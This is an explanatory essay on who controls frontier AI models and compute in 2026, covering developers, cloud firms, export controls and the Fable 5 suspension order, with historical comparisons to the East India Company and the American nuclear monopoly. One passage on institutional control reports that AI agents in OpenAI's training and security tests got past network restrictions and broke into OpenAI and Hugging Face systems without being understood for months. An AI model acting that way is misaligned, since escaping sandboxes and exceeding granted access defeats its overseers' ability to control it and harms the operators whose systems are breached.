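# Who controls frontier AI models and the computing power behind them: developers, states and rival centres of power

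## What it means to control a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi run on frontier models, and people use them to write software, draft and translate documents, and look for security flaws in computer networks. Very few companies can train such a model, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI in China. Most of the computing power needed for this is in the same two countries.

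Since 2022 governments have claimed a growing say over frontier models, and at least one developer has refused a government. Who should decide is an open question, and leaving it to either companies or governments carries a risk. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) notes that companies have huge commercial incentives, while governments may make high-stakes decisions in secret and with little public approval. Control of a model can take at least five forms, and different people hold them.

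### What there is to control

Training is a long computation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. The weights and the architecture, the plan a program follows to combine them, make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026) has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fit in a 2.8-terabyte file, small enough for a single hard drive, and a thief could copy it without removing the original. A model is closed if its developer keeps the file and sells only answers, and open-weight if anyone may download and run the file.

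Running a frontier model takes compute: chips, data centres and electricity. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey study of national AI capability, puts the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion dollars and its power supply at 130 to 180 megawatts. A cluster of that size is hard to move across a border, and a state can find, tax or search the data centre that houses it, or cut its power.

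Most people use a closed model only as a service, through an account, and whoever runs the service can grant or refuse access by person, country or type of request. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) counts withholding the weights as much a means of governing as written rules, because a user who never receives the file cannot break the rules on it. His list of layers covers data, compute, models, knowledge and energy, which suits his question of what a community could own in common. A list meant to show who can stop a model also needs separate layers for staff and law.

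Research staff matter because a rival with money and chips still needs to know how to train a model. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to a half of development cost, and add that money alone does not buy the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how. A developer can pay its researchers well and bind them to secrecy, but it cannot stop them from resigning. A state can refuse entry to foreign researchers or restrict their access to technology. Under the American "deemed export" doctrine, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

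The laws that apply to a model depend on where the machines are, where the company is based and the user's nationality. American export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or people, have expanded from hardware to services in less than four years. In October 2022 they were extended to advanced chips bound for China. A January 2025 rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models, but a new administration withdrew it that May, before its main duties took effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to a running service. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a break with the Cold War, when Western governments restricted machines and blueprints.

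### One query, and who could stop it

A hospital manager in Lyon, for example, might use a closed American model to summarise a supplier's contract. She uses the developer's own app, and the developer rents its machines from a cloud company.

The developer has the first chance to stop a user in France from using its model. It can refuse an account to her or to everyone in the country. Its filters can also block her question or the model's answer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards that block dangerous requests to Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, and monitoring that looks for requests the safeguards miss.

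Her question then goes to the cloud company's machines. The company could switch them off or end the developer's contract, but either step would stop many other people's questions as well as hers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, makes a similar distinction between the cloud provider, which can determine whether computing power is available at all, and the model provider, which can define acceptable uses.

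That changes if the hospital buys the same model directly from the cloud company. *Data protection*, a technical guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes how Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that Amazon's team owns and operates. The developer cannot enter those accounts and does not see the questions or answers. Here Amazon can stop the manager's query, and the developer has little control beyond its contract with Amazon.

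By its own account, the chip supplier cannot affect a query that is already under way. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, denies that its products contain any switch for disabling them remotely and opposes proposals to require one. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in saying this. A supplier in a dispute with a developer can still withhold the next delivery of chips, which would hurt the developer's next model but would not affect the current query.

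The US government can act at each of these points without physical access to the machines. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses using the models through cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the developer regardless of which company ran the machines. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department has long used the same instrument, a private letter that imposes a licence requirement on one firm, against exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment.

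The French government could forbid the manager to use the model, but it could not restore her access to it. A dependent state is one in this position, with no frontier developer of its own and a need for models that another state can withhold. If the hospital had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, no foreign developer, cloud company or ministry could have interrupted the query. The hospital would need only its own hardware, as long as French law allowed it to use the model.

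A party may hold all these switches and still lack control in a fuller sense. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time to change the outcome. It separates technical control, whether anyone can halt the system, from institutional control, whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to order the halt. The difference mattered at OpenAI in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's training runs and security tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI held the weights, ran the service and had the authority to stop the tests, but its engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May and did not understand what it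 meant until an audit in July.

### Possession, access and direction of use

Possessing a model, deciding who may use it and deciding what they may use it for are separate powers. Amazon possesses copies of models it does not own. The Commerce Department decided for some weeks who could use Fable 5, although it never had a copy of the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights still possesses the model but gives up nearly all control over who uses it and for what. It can set conditions in a licence, but it cannot close the account of a user who breaks them.

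Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 concerned different powers over a model, the power to direct its use and the power to decide who has access to it. The Pentagon dispute was about use. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the military not to use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon went on to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department's order was about access. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* finds the government inconsistent, because Commerce kept a testing agreement with a company the Pentagon had labelled a risk. That criticism is fair up to a point, but the two departments' aims were compatible, since one wanted fewer limits on its own use of a model and the other wanted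 fewer people to have access to one.

Disputes over how customers use a technology often end in decisions about access, because suppliers can readily cut customers off. In September 2025 Microsoft's president announced, in Smith (2025), *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had alleged that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls gathered by mass surveillance, a use to which Microsoft objected. Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides what to offer its customers.

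### The monopoly of force and rival centres of power

The usual standard for judging a state's control over dangerous things comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state by the means specific to it rather than by its aims, since states have pursued almost every aim. A state is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. Weber added that other institutions and individuals may use force to the extent that the state permits, so a private security guard acting with the state's permission does not break the monopoly.

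A state could therefore have the same relation to frontier models without owning any, provided that every developer needed its permission to hold them. The United States moved partway toward this in 2026. The June order was one step, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Weber's definition also requires the state's claim to be legitimate and to succeed, and here the American position is weaker, although Anthropic did obey the June order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority for the order plausible and the facts murky. Harvard Law Review is more doubtful. It considers it a considerable stretch to treat answering a user's question as a release of the technology, because the user never receives the weights.

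The comparison with armed force is weakest on territory, because soldiers act only where they are, while a closed model serves users in a hundred countries from machines in one. The state that governs the developer therefore governs access for all of those users. A published model file may run in any country with enough chips, and no single government controls it.

A rival centre of power is a body able to pursue its own ends against a state's will without being quickly stopped. To be one, a company needs some protection against the state's ordinary means of stopping it (arrest, seizure, refusing a licence and cutting a power line), even if it has great wealth or a capability that the state lacks. An American developer has little such protection, because its staff, offices and many of its machines are within reach of American courts. In June, Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with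 the order, but it complied. Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, describes a more even balance. States keep their power over markets, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, but a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Much of the economy, he adds, now depends on those companies' success. A government may therefore have the power to stop a developer but not use it because the economic damage would be too great.

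The answer also depends on which state is involved. Microsoft is subject to American law, but it could still cut off part of another country's defence ministry from its services.

A foreign state becomes a rival centre of power in this field when it has a frontier model that no other state can take away, either because it trained the model at home or because it keeps the weights of someone else's model on its own machines. Allies may want that independence as much as enemies do. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, but Europe also paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

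### Exclusive lead and calendar lag

The value of a capability to its holder depends on the exclusive lead, which is the period in which nobody else has the capability or a substitute for it. If one developer's model can first do a task in January and a competitor's can first do it in September, the exclusive lead is eight months. If a team of human experts using an older model can get the same result in May, the lead is four months.

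Calendar lag is the time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. Because the leader keeps moving, the lag can stay at eight months for a decade, with the follower gaining each capability eight months after the leader. A constant lag therefore gives the leader a series of short exclusive leads, which matter most if the leader can use one to do something the follower cannot later undo. Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others, a decisive strategic advantage.

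Matching an older model is cheaper than building the newest one. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so after two years the same performance takes an eighth of the compute. Meanwhile, the cost of the newest models has been multiplying by between 2 and 3.5 each year. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that this model will by definition trail the systems its adversaries may have.

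Holders and governments also disagree about whether an exclusive lead exists. In its complaint about the June order, Anthropic argued in effect that it had no such lead in the capability at issue. It said that the flaws Fable 5 had found in a demonstration were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

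### Who holds what in 2026

| Layer | Present holders | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI; cloud companies with copies for serving | A copy of the file |
| Open weights | Anyone who has downloaded them; Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are leading publishers | For the publishers, only the next release |
| Chips | NVIDIA as designer, factories in Taiwan as makers | Further deliveries |
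| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Machine time |
| Access to the service | The developer, or a cloud company that offers the model | An account or an answer |
| Know-how | The developers' research staff | Their work |
| Law | Above all the United States and China | A licence |

Google appears in three rows, counting the service it runs for its own models, and no company appears in every row. The two governments own few of the things in the table but can influence most of them through firms in their countries.

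### Four facts to compare

Four facts about each case help show whether early and exclusive possession of a capability prevents rival centres of power or produces them over time: who held the capability, how long they held it alone, what those shut out did, and how the holder's relationship with the state ended up. The AI disputes can supply the first three but offer little evidence on the fourth, because the oldest began in October 2022 and none has finished. Scenarios and policy proposals don't fill this gap, because their writers imagine the outcomes.

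Some historical comparisons are useful because their outcomes are known. The East India Company was a private firm with an army, the closest recorded case of a company holding the kind of power that defines a state. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, the clearest case of a state with an exclusive lead. In the 1990s, the US government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but encryption is software that anyone can copy, like a file of model weights.

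## The East India Company and the end of private armies

When Weber defined the state in 1919 by its monopoly of force, that monopoly was still fairly new. For centuries European rulers had relied on armed nobles at home, and had hired or licensed ship owners, mercenary captains and trading companies to fight for them abroad. Rulers took these military powers back one at a time, and Britain needed about a century to do so with the East India Company.

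### Why rulers licensed force and then reclaimed it

The American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, likened early governments to protection rackets. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for keeping it away, and kings who started wars and taxed their subjects for defence did much the same. In Tilly's account, a ruler needed money to beat his rivals abroad, but his tax collectors could not work where a local lord had his own army. Once the ruler had disarmed the lord, he could collect more and fight a larger war. Tilly calls the struggle against outside rivals war making and the struggle against inside rivals state making. Each encouraged the other, though nobody was planning a modern state.

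Merchants had a reason to put up with this. Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince collects 75 in taxes, spends 50 on armed force and keeps the other 25. A merchant who pays 10 of the 75 still has an advantage over foreign competitors who must pay their own princes 15 for the same protection.

The lords were harder to deal with, because kings needed their troops to fight wars but any lord might turn his troops against the king. In England the Tudors broke up the lords' bands of armed retainers and pulled down their fortresses. In France Cardinal Richelieu was declaring force a royal monopoly by the later 1620s, but it took another half-century to become one. By the later eighteenth century most European monarchs had permanent armies far larger than any other armed body in their territory. The essay is better read as a model than as a proof, because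 Tilly admits that it contains "no evidence worthy of the name".

A king who had disarmed his dukes could still license a raider to rob foreign ships. Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) examines how states came to control the violence that their subjects carried abroad. Rulers who were short of money let private people pay for ships and soldiers in return for a share of the profits. From about 1600, rulers also had what Thomson calls plausible deniability, because they could profit from a successful venture but call it a private matter if it caused a quarrel with another state.

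That excuse worked only while other rulers accepted it. They gradually began to hold each state responsible for violence from its territory, and a country could no longer safely claim to be neutral if its citizens served in one side's army. Thomson finds that the pressure to disarm private fighters came from other states, and that citizens often resisted it. Each practice ended separately, after it had caused particular disputes, and no government set out to abolish private violence in general.

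### Privateers and the Paris Declaration of 1856

A privateer was a privately owned warship that a government commissioned to attack enemy shipping. Its owner kept some or all of what it captured. Henry III of England issued the first commissions in 1243 and took half the proceeds. Francis Drake's raid on Peru in the sixteenth century repaid his backers, including Elizabeth I, 47 times over. Privateers also helped weak naval powers. In the War of 1812, by Thomson's figures, 517 American privateers captured 1,300 prizes worth about $39 million.

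But privateers also robbed neutrals. During the Seven Years' War, some British crews seized ships that British courts had just released. In 1780, Russia and other neutral states agreed to defend their shipping by force. Such protests led to tighter rules for privateers but not a ban.

In 1856, seven governments meeting in Paris after the Crimean War agreed to ban privateering. In exchange, Britain gave up its claimed right to take enemy goods, other than war supplies, from neutral ships. Other states had to accept both terms to join, and 42 of the 46 invited did so within two years. The United States refused because it wanted the powers to protect all private property at sea first. In 1861, when it was the stronger side at sea in its civil war, it tried to join, hoping to have Confederate privateers treated as pirates, but Britain and France would not apply the ban to the Confederacy.

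Thomson argues that the relative power of states did not decide how private violence ended, but privateering only partly fits that argument. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told Queen Victoria that Britain had the most trade for privateers to attack and the largest navy, which could do the work of privateers. A ban therefore took a cheap weapon away from weaker rivals. But to get it, Britain had to give up a right that its own politicians had called the mainstay of its naval power.

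### A company with an army

The East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter that gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Merchants needed a charter because English subjects could not trade abroad without permission and a company otherwise had no legal authority over its employees overseas. The Crown sold such privileges to raise money that Parliament did not control. The voyage to India took about five months, too long for anyone in London to direct a fort or a fleet there, so the Crown gave the Company the powers to do so itself. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces the growth of these powers through the charters. From 1661 the Company could raise its own forces and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint its own money.

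English merchants excluded by the Company's monopoly traded anyway, went to court or lobbied Parliament. When the Company had the ship of one such merchant, Thomas Sandys, stopped on the Thames, he argued that the monopoly was void. The judges ruled for the Company, but on the ground that the trade belonged to the King, who could grant it as he chose. A rival company also formed, and the two merged in 1709. The charter did not bind foreigners, and the Company fought the Portuguese, the Dutch and later the French for access to Asian ports. It kept its legal monopoly on English trade with India until 1813, but it did not have a comparable lead over its rivals in armed force.

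The Company's conquests began in Bengal, whose ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked its fort at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive retook the city in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June, after two of the nawab's generals had agreed to hold back their troops. The Company installed a new nawab. In 1764 it won another war, fought after a later nawab abolished customs duties and so ended the advantage its employees had enjoyed from being exempt. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Srivastava puts the number of taxpayers at ten million, twice the population of England.

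From then on Tilly's cycle of war and taxation worked for a company, as taxes paid for soldiers who conquered more land to tax. The Company had about 9,000 Indian soldiers, called sepoys, in 1765 and 100,000 by 1782, according to Thomson. By 1800, Srivastava writes, its forces were larger than England's own and it ruled a fifth of the world. The French had lost their last Indian settlements in 1761, but the Indian states held out longer. The Company fought four wars against Mysore and three against the Maratha rulers of central and western India. It became supreme in most of India only after the last Maratha war, in the late 1810s, and remained so for about forty years.

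Even before 1765 the Company could pressure its own government. After the King's forces helped to capture the French settlement of Pondichéry in 1761, the Company's governor at Madras demanded the town as Company property. The officers there refused, so he threatened to stop feeding the King's troops, and the government gave in.

### Payments, loans and charters

Parliament's first serious attempt to control the Company was about money. In 1767 the directors declared that Bengal's taxes belonged to the Company and that the public had no claim to a share. The prime minister, Lord Chatham, answered that the new territory belonged to the Crown. The Company's defenders said that it merely collected taxes under a grant from the Mughal emperor, so Parliament had nothing to take over. After an inquiry the two sides left ownership unresolved, and the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000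 a year. The government now also drew part of its income from Bengal, which gave it a reason to leave the Company alone.

A few years later the Company could no longer pay. Wars, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to smugglers had ruined its finances, and in 1772 it needed a loan of £1.4 million according to Thomson, or £1.5 million according to Srivastava. The prime minister, Lord North, would lend the money only if Parliament controlled the appointment of a governor-general. The directors replied that they would rather go without the loan. They cared most about appointments because an exchange of letters with India took ten months, and whoever held a post there could start and end a war before London heard of it.

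The Act of 1773 was a compromise. Parliament chose the governor-general, but it chose Warren Hastings, who had already governed Calcutta for the Company, and the directors still filled many of the other posts. North did not press the claim that Bengal belonged to the state. He also left the Company's trade monopoly alone, because Indian revenue reached Britain mainly through it. The loan probably gave Parliament its best leverage over the Company in the eighteenth century, and North used it cautiously.

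Control over appointments failed its first hard test. In June 1782 Parliament told the directors to dismiss Hastings for imprisoning an Indian ruler. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, arguing that he was fighting a war and doing well.

Parliament turned to supervision with the India Act of 1784. The Act gave a Board of Control, made up of six commissioners, the power to approve the Company's political decisions and to send orders to India in the Company's name. The directors continued to run the trade. The Act also forbade further schemes of conquest, but this had little effect, and the Company went on to fight Mysore, the Marathas, Nepal, Burma and the Sikhs. These later wars are weaker evidence of a company defying its state than the earlier ones, because ministers could now give the Company orders.

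Edmund Burke, who had defended the Company's charter in the 1760s, led the impeachment of Hastings in 1788. Hastings had claimed the Company's authority over the district of Benares came from Mughal law, not from any British Act. Burke answered that no government could hand over its supreme power in this way. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, as Burke had expected, given the Company's friends in Parliament. By then the trial had kept the Company's conduct before Parliament for seven years.

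Parliament had its next opportunities to limit the Company when the charter came up for renewal. In 1813 it opened most of the India trade to other British merchants, leaving the Company a monopoly only on tea and the China trade. The same Act declared the "undoubted sovereignty" of the Crown over the Company's territories. Diplomats had wanted such a statement for years, because foreign governments could not tell who they were dealing with in India. France and the Netherlands accepted British sovereignty there in 1814. At the next renewal, in 1833, Parliament ended the remaining monopoly and told the Company to close its commercial business. The Company continued to govern India, but as an agent of the British state.

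In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the rebellion spread across northern India. Britain suppressed it, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory, governing powers and armed forces to the Crown. A cabinet minister replaced the directors. Shareholders kept their capital stock and future dividends, and the Company remained a legal entity until 1874.

Parliament took 93 years after the Company was granted Bengal's taxes to remove it from government. The delay was partly due to revenue and partly to the Company's friends in Parliament. Many members also regarded a charter as property and feared what might follow if the state could take it. Srivastava adds that Europeans of the time were used to several bodies sharing sovereign powers, so they saw no contradiction in a trading company having an army.

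Historians disagree about why the British state finally took control of the Company. Srivastava read the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders and found that their language changed. In 1698 the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a competitor, but in 1772 they spoke only of rights, as if they no longer owed their powers to anyone. On this view, the state acted because the Company claimed to be sovereign in its own right. The evidence is suggestive, but a petition of 1783 mentions privileges again, and the directors discussed sovereignty most often in response to the Act of 1773, so some of that talk resulted from regulation rather than causing it. Thomson puts more weight on foreign governments, which explains the wording of the 1813 Charter Act well. Neither theory is needed to explain why Britain transferred the Company's powers to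 the Crown in 1858, after the Company's own troops rebelled.

### Soldiers, territory and revenue

Several writers have compared today's technology companies with the East India Company. In her essay *The AI Raj*, as reported by StratNews Global, Allison Stanger argues that these firms are gradually taking over government functions in information, infrastructure and money, much as the Company moved from trade into rule. Indy Johar accepts only part of the comparison. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Company-State*, he says that most modern firms neither govern territory nor collect taxes, and that their power comes from running systems on which governments and populations depend. This difference matters because Britain ended the Company's power by taking over its soldiers, territory and revenue.

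An AI developer has nothing like the soldiers. A state that seized the weights would still depend for the next model on research staff who can resign. The Crown took over a trained army that could go on doing the same work for a new paymaster. (Soldiers can refuse as well, as the Company had found out in 1857.)

Data centres are a little like territory because they are hard to move, but nobody lives in them, and American courts have jurisdiction over many of those that American developers use. The Company's land, by contrast, was half a year's journey from Parliament. In the early 1800s Parliament complained that a body like the Company would endanger the state if its wealth were closer.

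Revenue is the closest parallel between the Company and an AI developer, since both need a large income to maintain what makes them powerful. But a developer's customers can move to a competitor or run an open-weight model, whereas a farmer in Bengal could not choose a different tax collector. Customers could lose that choice if one developer gained a monopoly. A column in ThePrint argues that current valuations of AI companies make sense only if one of them does, and that such a company might be the most powerful in history.

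The comparison with the East India Company may fit rockets better than AI models. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a Cambridge working paper, applies it to SpaceX and describes companies as a means by which nations project power into space. The English Crown used the Company in much the same way at sea. Frontier AI developers built their models without a charter, so a government can't wait for one to expire. It would have to use something else the developer needs as leverage. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic bears on whether that would be enough against a developer determined to resist.

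The Company's history is also evidence against treating companies and states as natural enemies. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel object to that view of the AI industry and describe how each side can strengthen or weaken the other. Britain and the Company strengthened each other for most of two centuries. The Crown granted the Company a monopoly to keep competitors out of a valuable trade, and that monopoly helped the Company become a rival centre of power, which later told Parliament that the state had no right to Bengal's taxes.

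The Company was a rival mainly in India, however. In London it needed loans and a charter, and it lost power whenever it had to ask for either. Bengal had no such leverage. *The Invisible Charter* compares Bengal's position with that of countries that use frontier models but cannot inspect, copy or refuse them, and argues that technical reliance gradually gives the developer power to set those countries' rules. The two cases are alike in one respect, since a dependent state, like Bengal, may find that only a foreign government can restrain the company. But the Company took Bengal by war and kept an army there, while a country that rents a model can stop paying for it, though how freely depends on whether it can get another.

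## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States government controlled the atomic bomb from the start because its Army had run the wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, whereas Britain had spent nearly a century taking an army away from a company. American scientists exploded the first bomb on 16 July 1945, and in August American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For four years and six weeks, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, only the United States had a weapon with which one aircraft could destroy a city.

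### State ownership and secrecy by default

Congress spent the first postwar year arguing over who should run the programme. Many of the scientists opposed an early bill because it left too much to the Army. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the President chose and the Senate confirmed. Army and Navy representatives sat on a liaison committee and could take a complaint as far as the President. The Commission could make bombs only with the President's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, the military got custody of nearly every weapon from the Eisenhower administration onward but still could not use one without presidential authority.

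Fissile material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. The Act made the Commission the owner of all such material in the country, including any that a private laboratory might produce later, and required it to pay compensation for what it took. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could operate these plants under contract, with frequent inspections. Anyone could own uranium ore in private ground, but miners needed a licence to sell it once they had dug it out. Researchers could apply for fissile material in amounts too small for a weapon.

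The Act made nuclear information secret by default, whereas other government information became secret only when an official classified it. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power, except what the Commission had cleared for publication. A physicist's idea could therefore be secret as soon as he had it, even if he had never worked for the government. Passing such data to a foreign country with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty if the jury recommended it. The Act also forbade exchanging information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

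Even the number of bombs was secret. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's principal author, complained in a 1949 speech that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. The speech appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

### Two plans for international ownership

While Congress debated the Act, the State Department sought terms on which the United States could give up the monopoly. It requested a plan from five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In March 1946 they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the consultants' chairman.

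The consultants first considered inspection but soon decided that it could not work alone. Civilian and military programmes use the same materials and processes through most of their stages, so a working plant reveals little about its owner's intentions. A single uranium-enrichment plant of one common type would need about 300 inspectors to check people as well as meters, and nobody good enough for the job would want it. The inspectors would also have to keep up with the science, since they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they did not know.

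The report therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, own all fissile material and run the plants that made it. It would release small amounts to individual countries for peaceful uses, and other research would stay in national or private hands. Any uranium mine opened by a government would then be evidence of a violation, whatever purpose the government claimed. The plan depended on uranium being indispensable. If clay or iron would do as well, the consultants wrote, protection would be vastly more difficult.

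President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations that June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but was less definite about how mines would be controlled, which would depend on the deposit. The Authority would manage every plant producing dangerous quantities of fissile material, own the product and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Baruch's main addition was punishment for violators. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so no great power should be able to use its United Nations veto to protect a violator. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

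Andrei Gromyko rejected the plan for the Soviet Union on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the new body would decide by majority vote, outside the Security Council, and that the United States could count on the majority. An equal obstacle was that Soviet leaders would have had to let foreigners survey their uranium while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's own proposal put the ban first and the controls later. The US Navy made agreement harder by exploding two bombs at Bikini atoll that same July. On 30 December the United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan went no further because Gromyko could still veto it in the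 Security Council.

Better terms would probably not have changed the result. Soviet papers in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin's crash programme had already been under way for ten months when Baruch spoke.

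### How many bombs, and how long

The official count of American bombs comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures but shows a similar pattern. The forecasts come from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), published in the agency's own journal.

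| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count | CIA forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | None (the CIA did not exist yet) |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

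For most of the monopoly, then, the United States had little to threaten anyone with. According to notes to an Energy Department history, in a copy held by ICAAD, the stockpile in April 1947 consisted of parts for perhaps seven bombs, none fully assembled. By the official count, the United States added more than two thirds of its 1949 stockpile that year.

The earliest forecast of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last was the most accurate. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, gave the American and British lead no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, talked of up to twenty. The CIA's estimate, mid-1953, fell between the two. The agency repeated it on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Its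 analysts did so again in September, three days before Truman announced the explosion, as Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

Western analysts underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain. The United States had a near-monopoly of rich ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent. An Anglo-American trust bought up foreign supplies, and from April 1946 Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. Analysts assumed that these controls were working, but by early 1947 they had evidence to the contrary. A source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made between three and five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no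 use outside the nuclear industry, and 30 tons was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and decided that Soviet mines could not supply so much ore, but Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that no Western agency knew about. That June, the CIA drew up a worst case which assumed that the Soviet programme would now move as fast as the American one had. It put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950, only four months later than the actual test.

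### Spies and factories

Soviet spies had reached the Manhattan Project during the war. The most useful was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with a British team. But their intelligence did little for the Soviet programme at first. Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American project but felt no urgency, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which reported research by the historian David Holloway. Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected that the reports were meant to trick the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on something with no future.

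Hiroshima ended that doubt, and on 20 August 1945 Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee on the bomb. By the late 1940s hundreds of thousands of people, including construction workers, worked at the programme's sites, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, could have anything he asked for. According to the New York Review of Books, he chose to follow the American route, for which Fuchs had supplied much of the detail. The device he tested in 1949 was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

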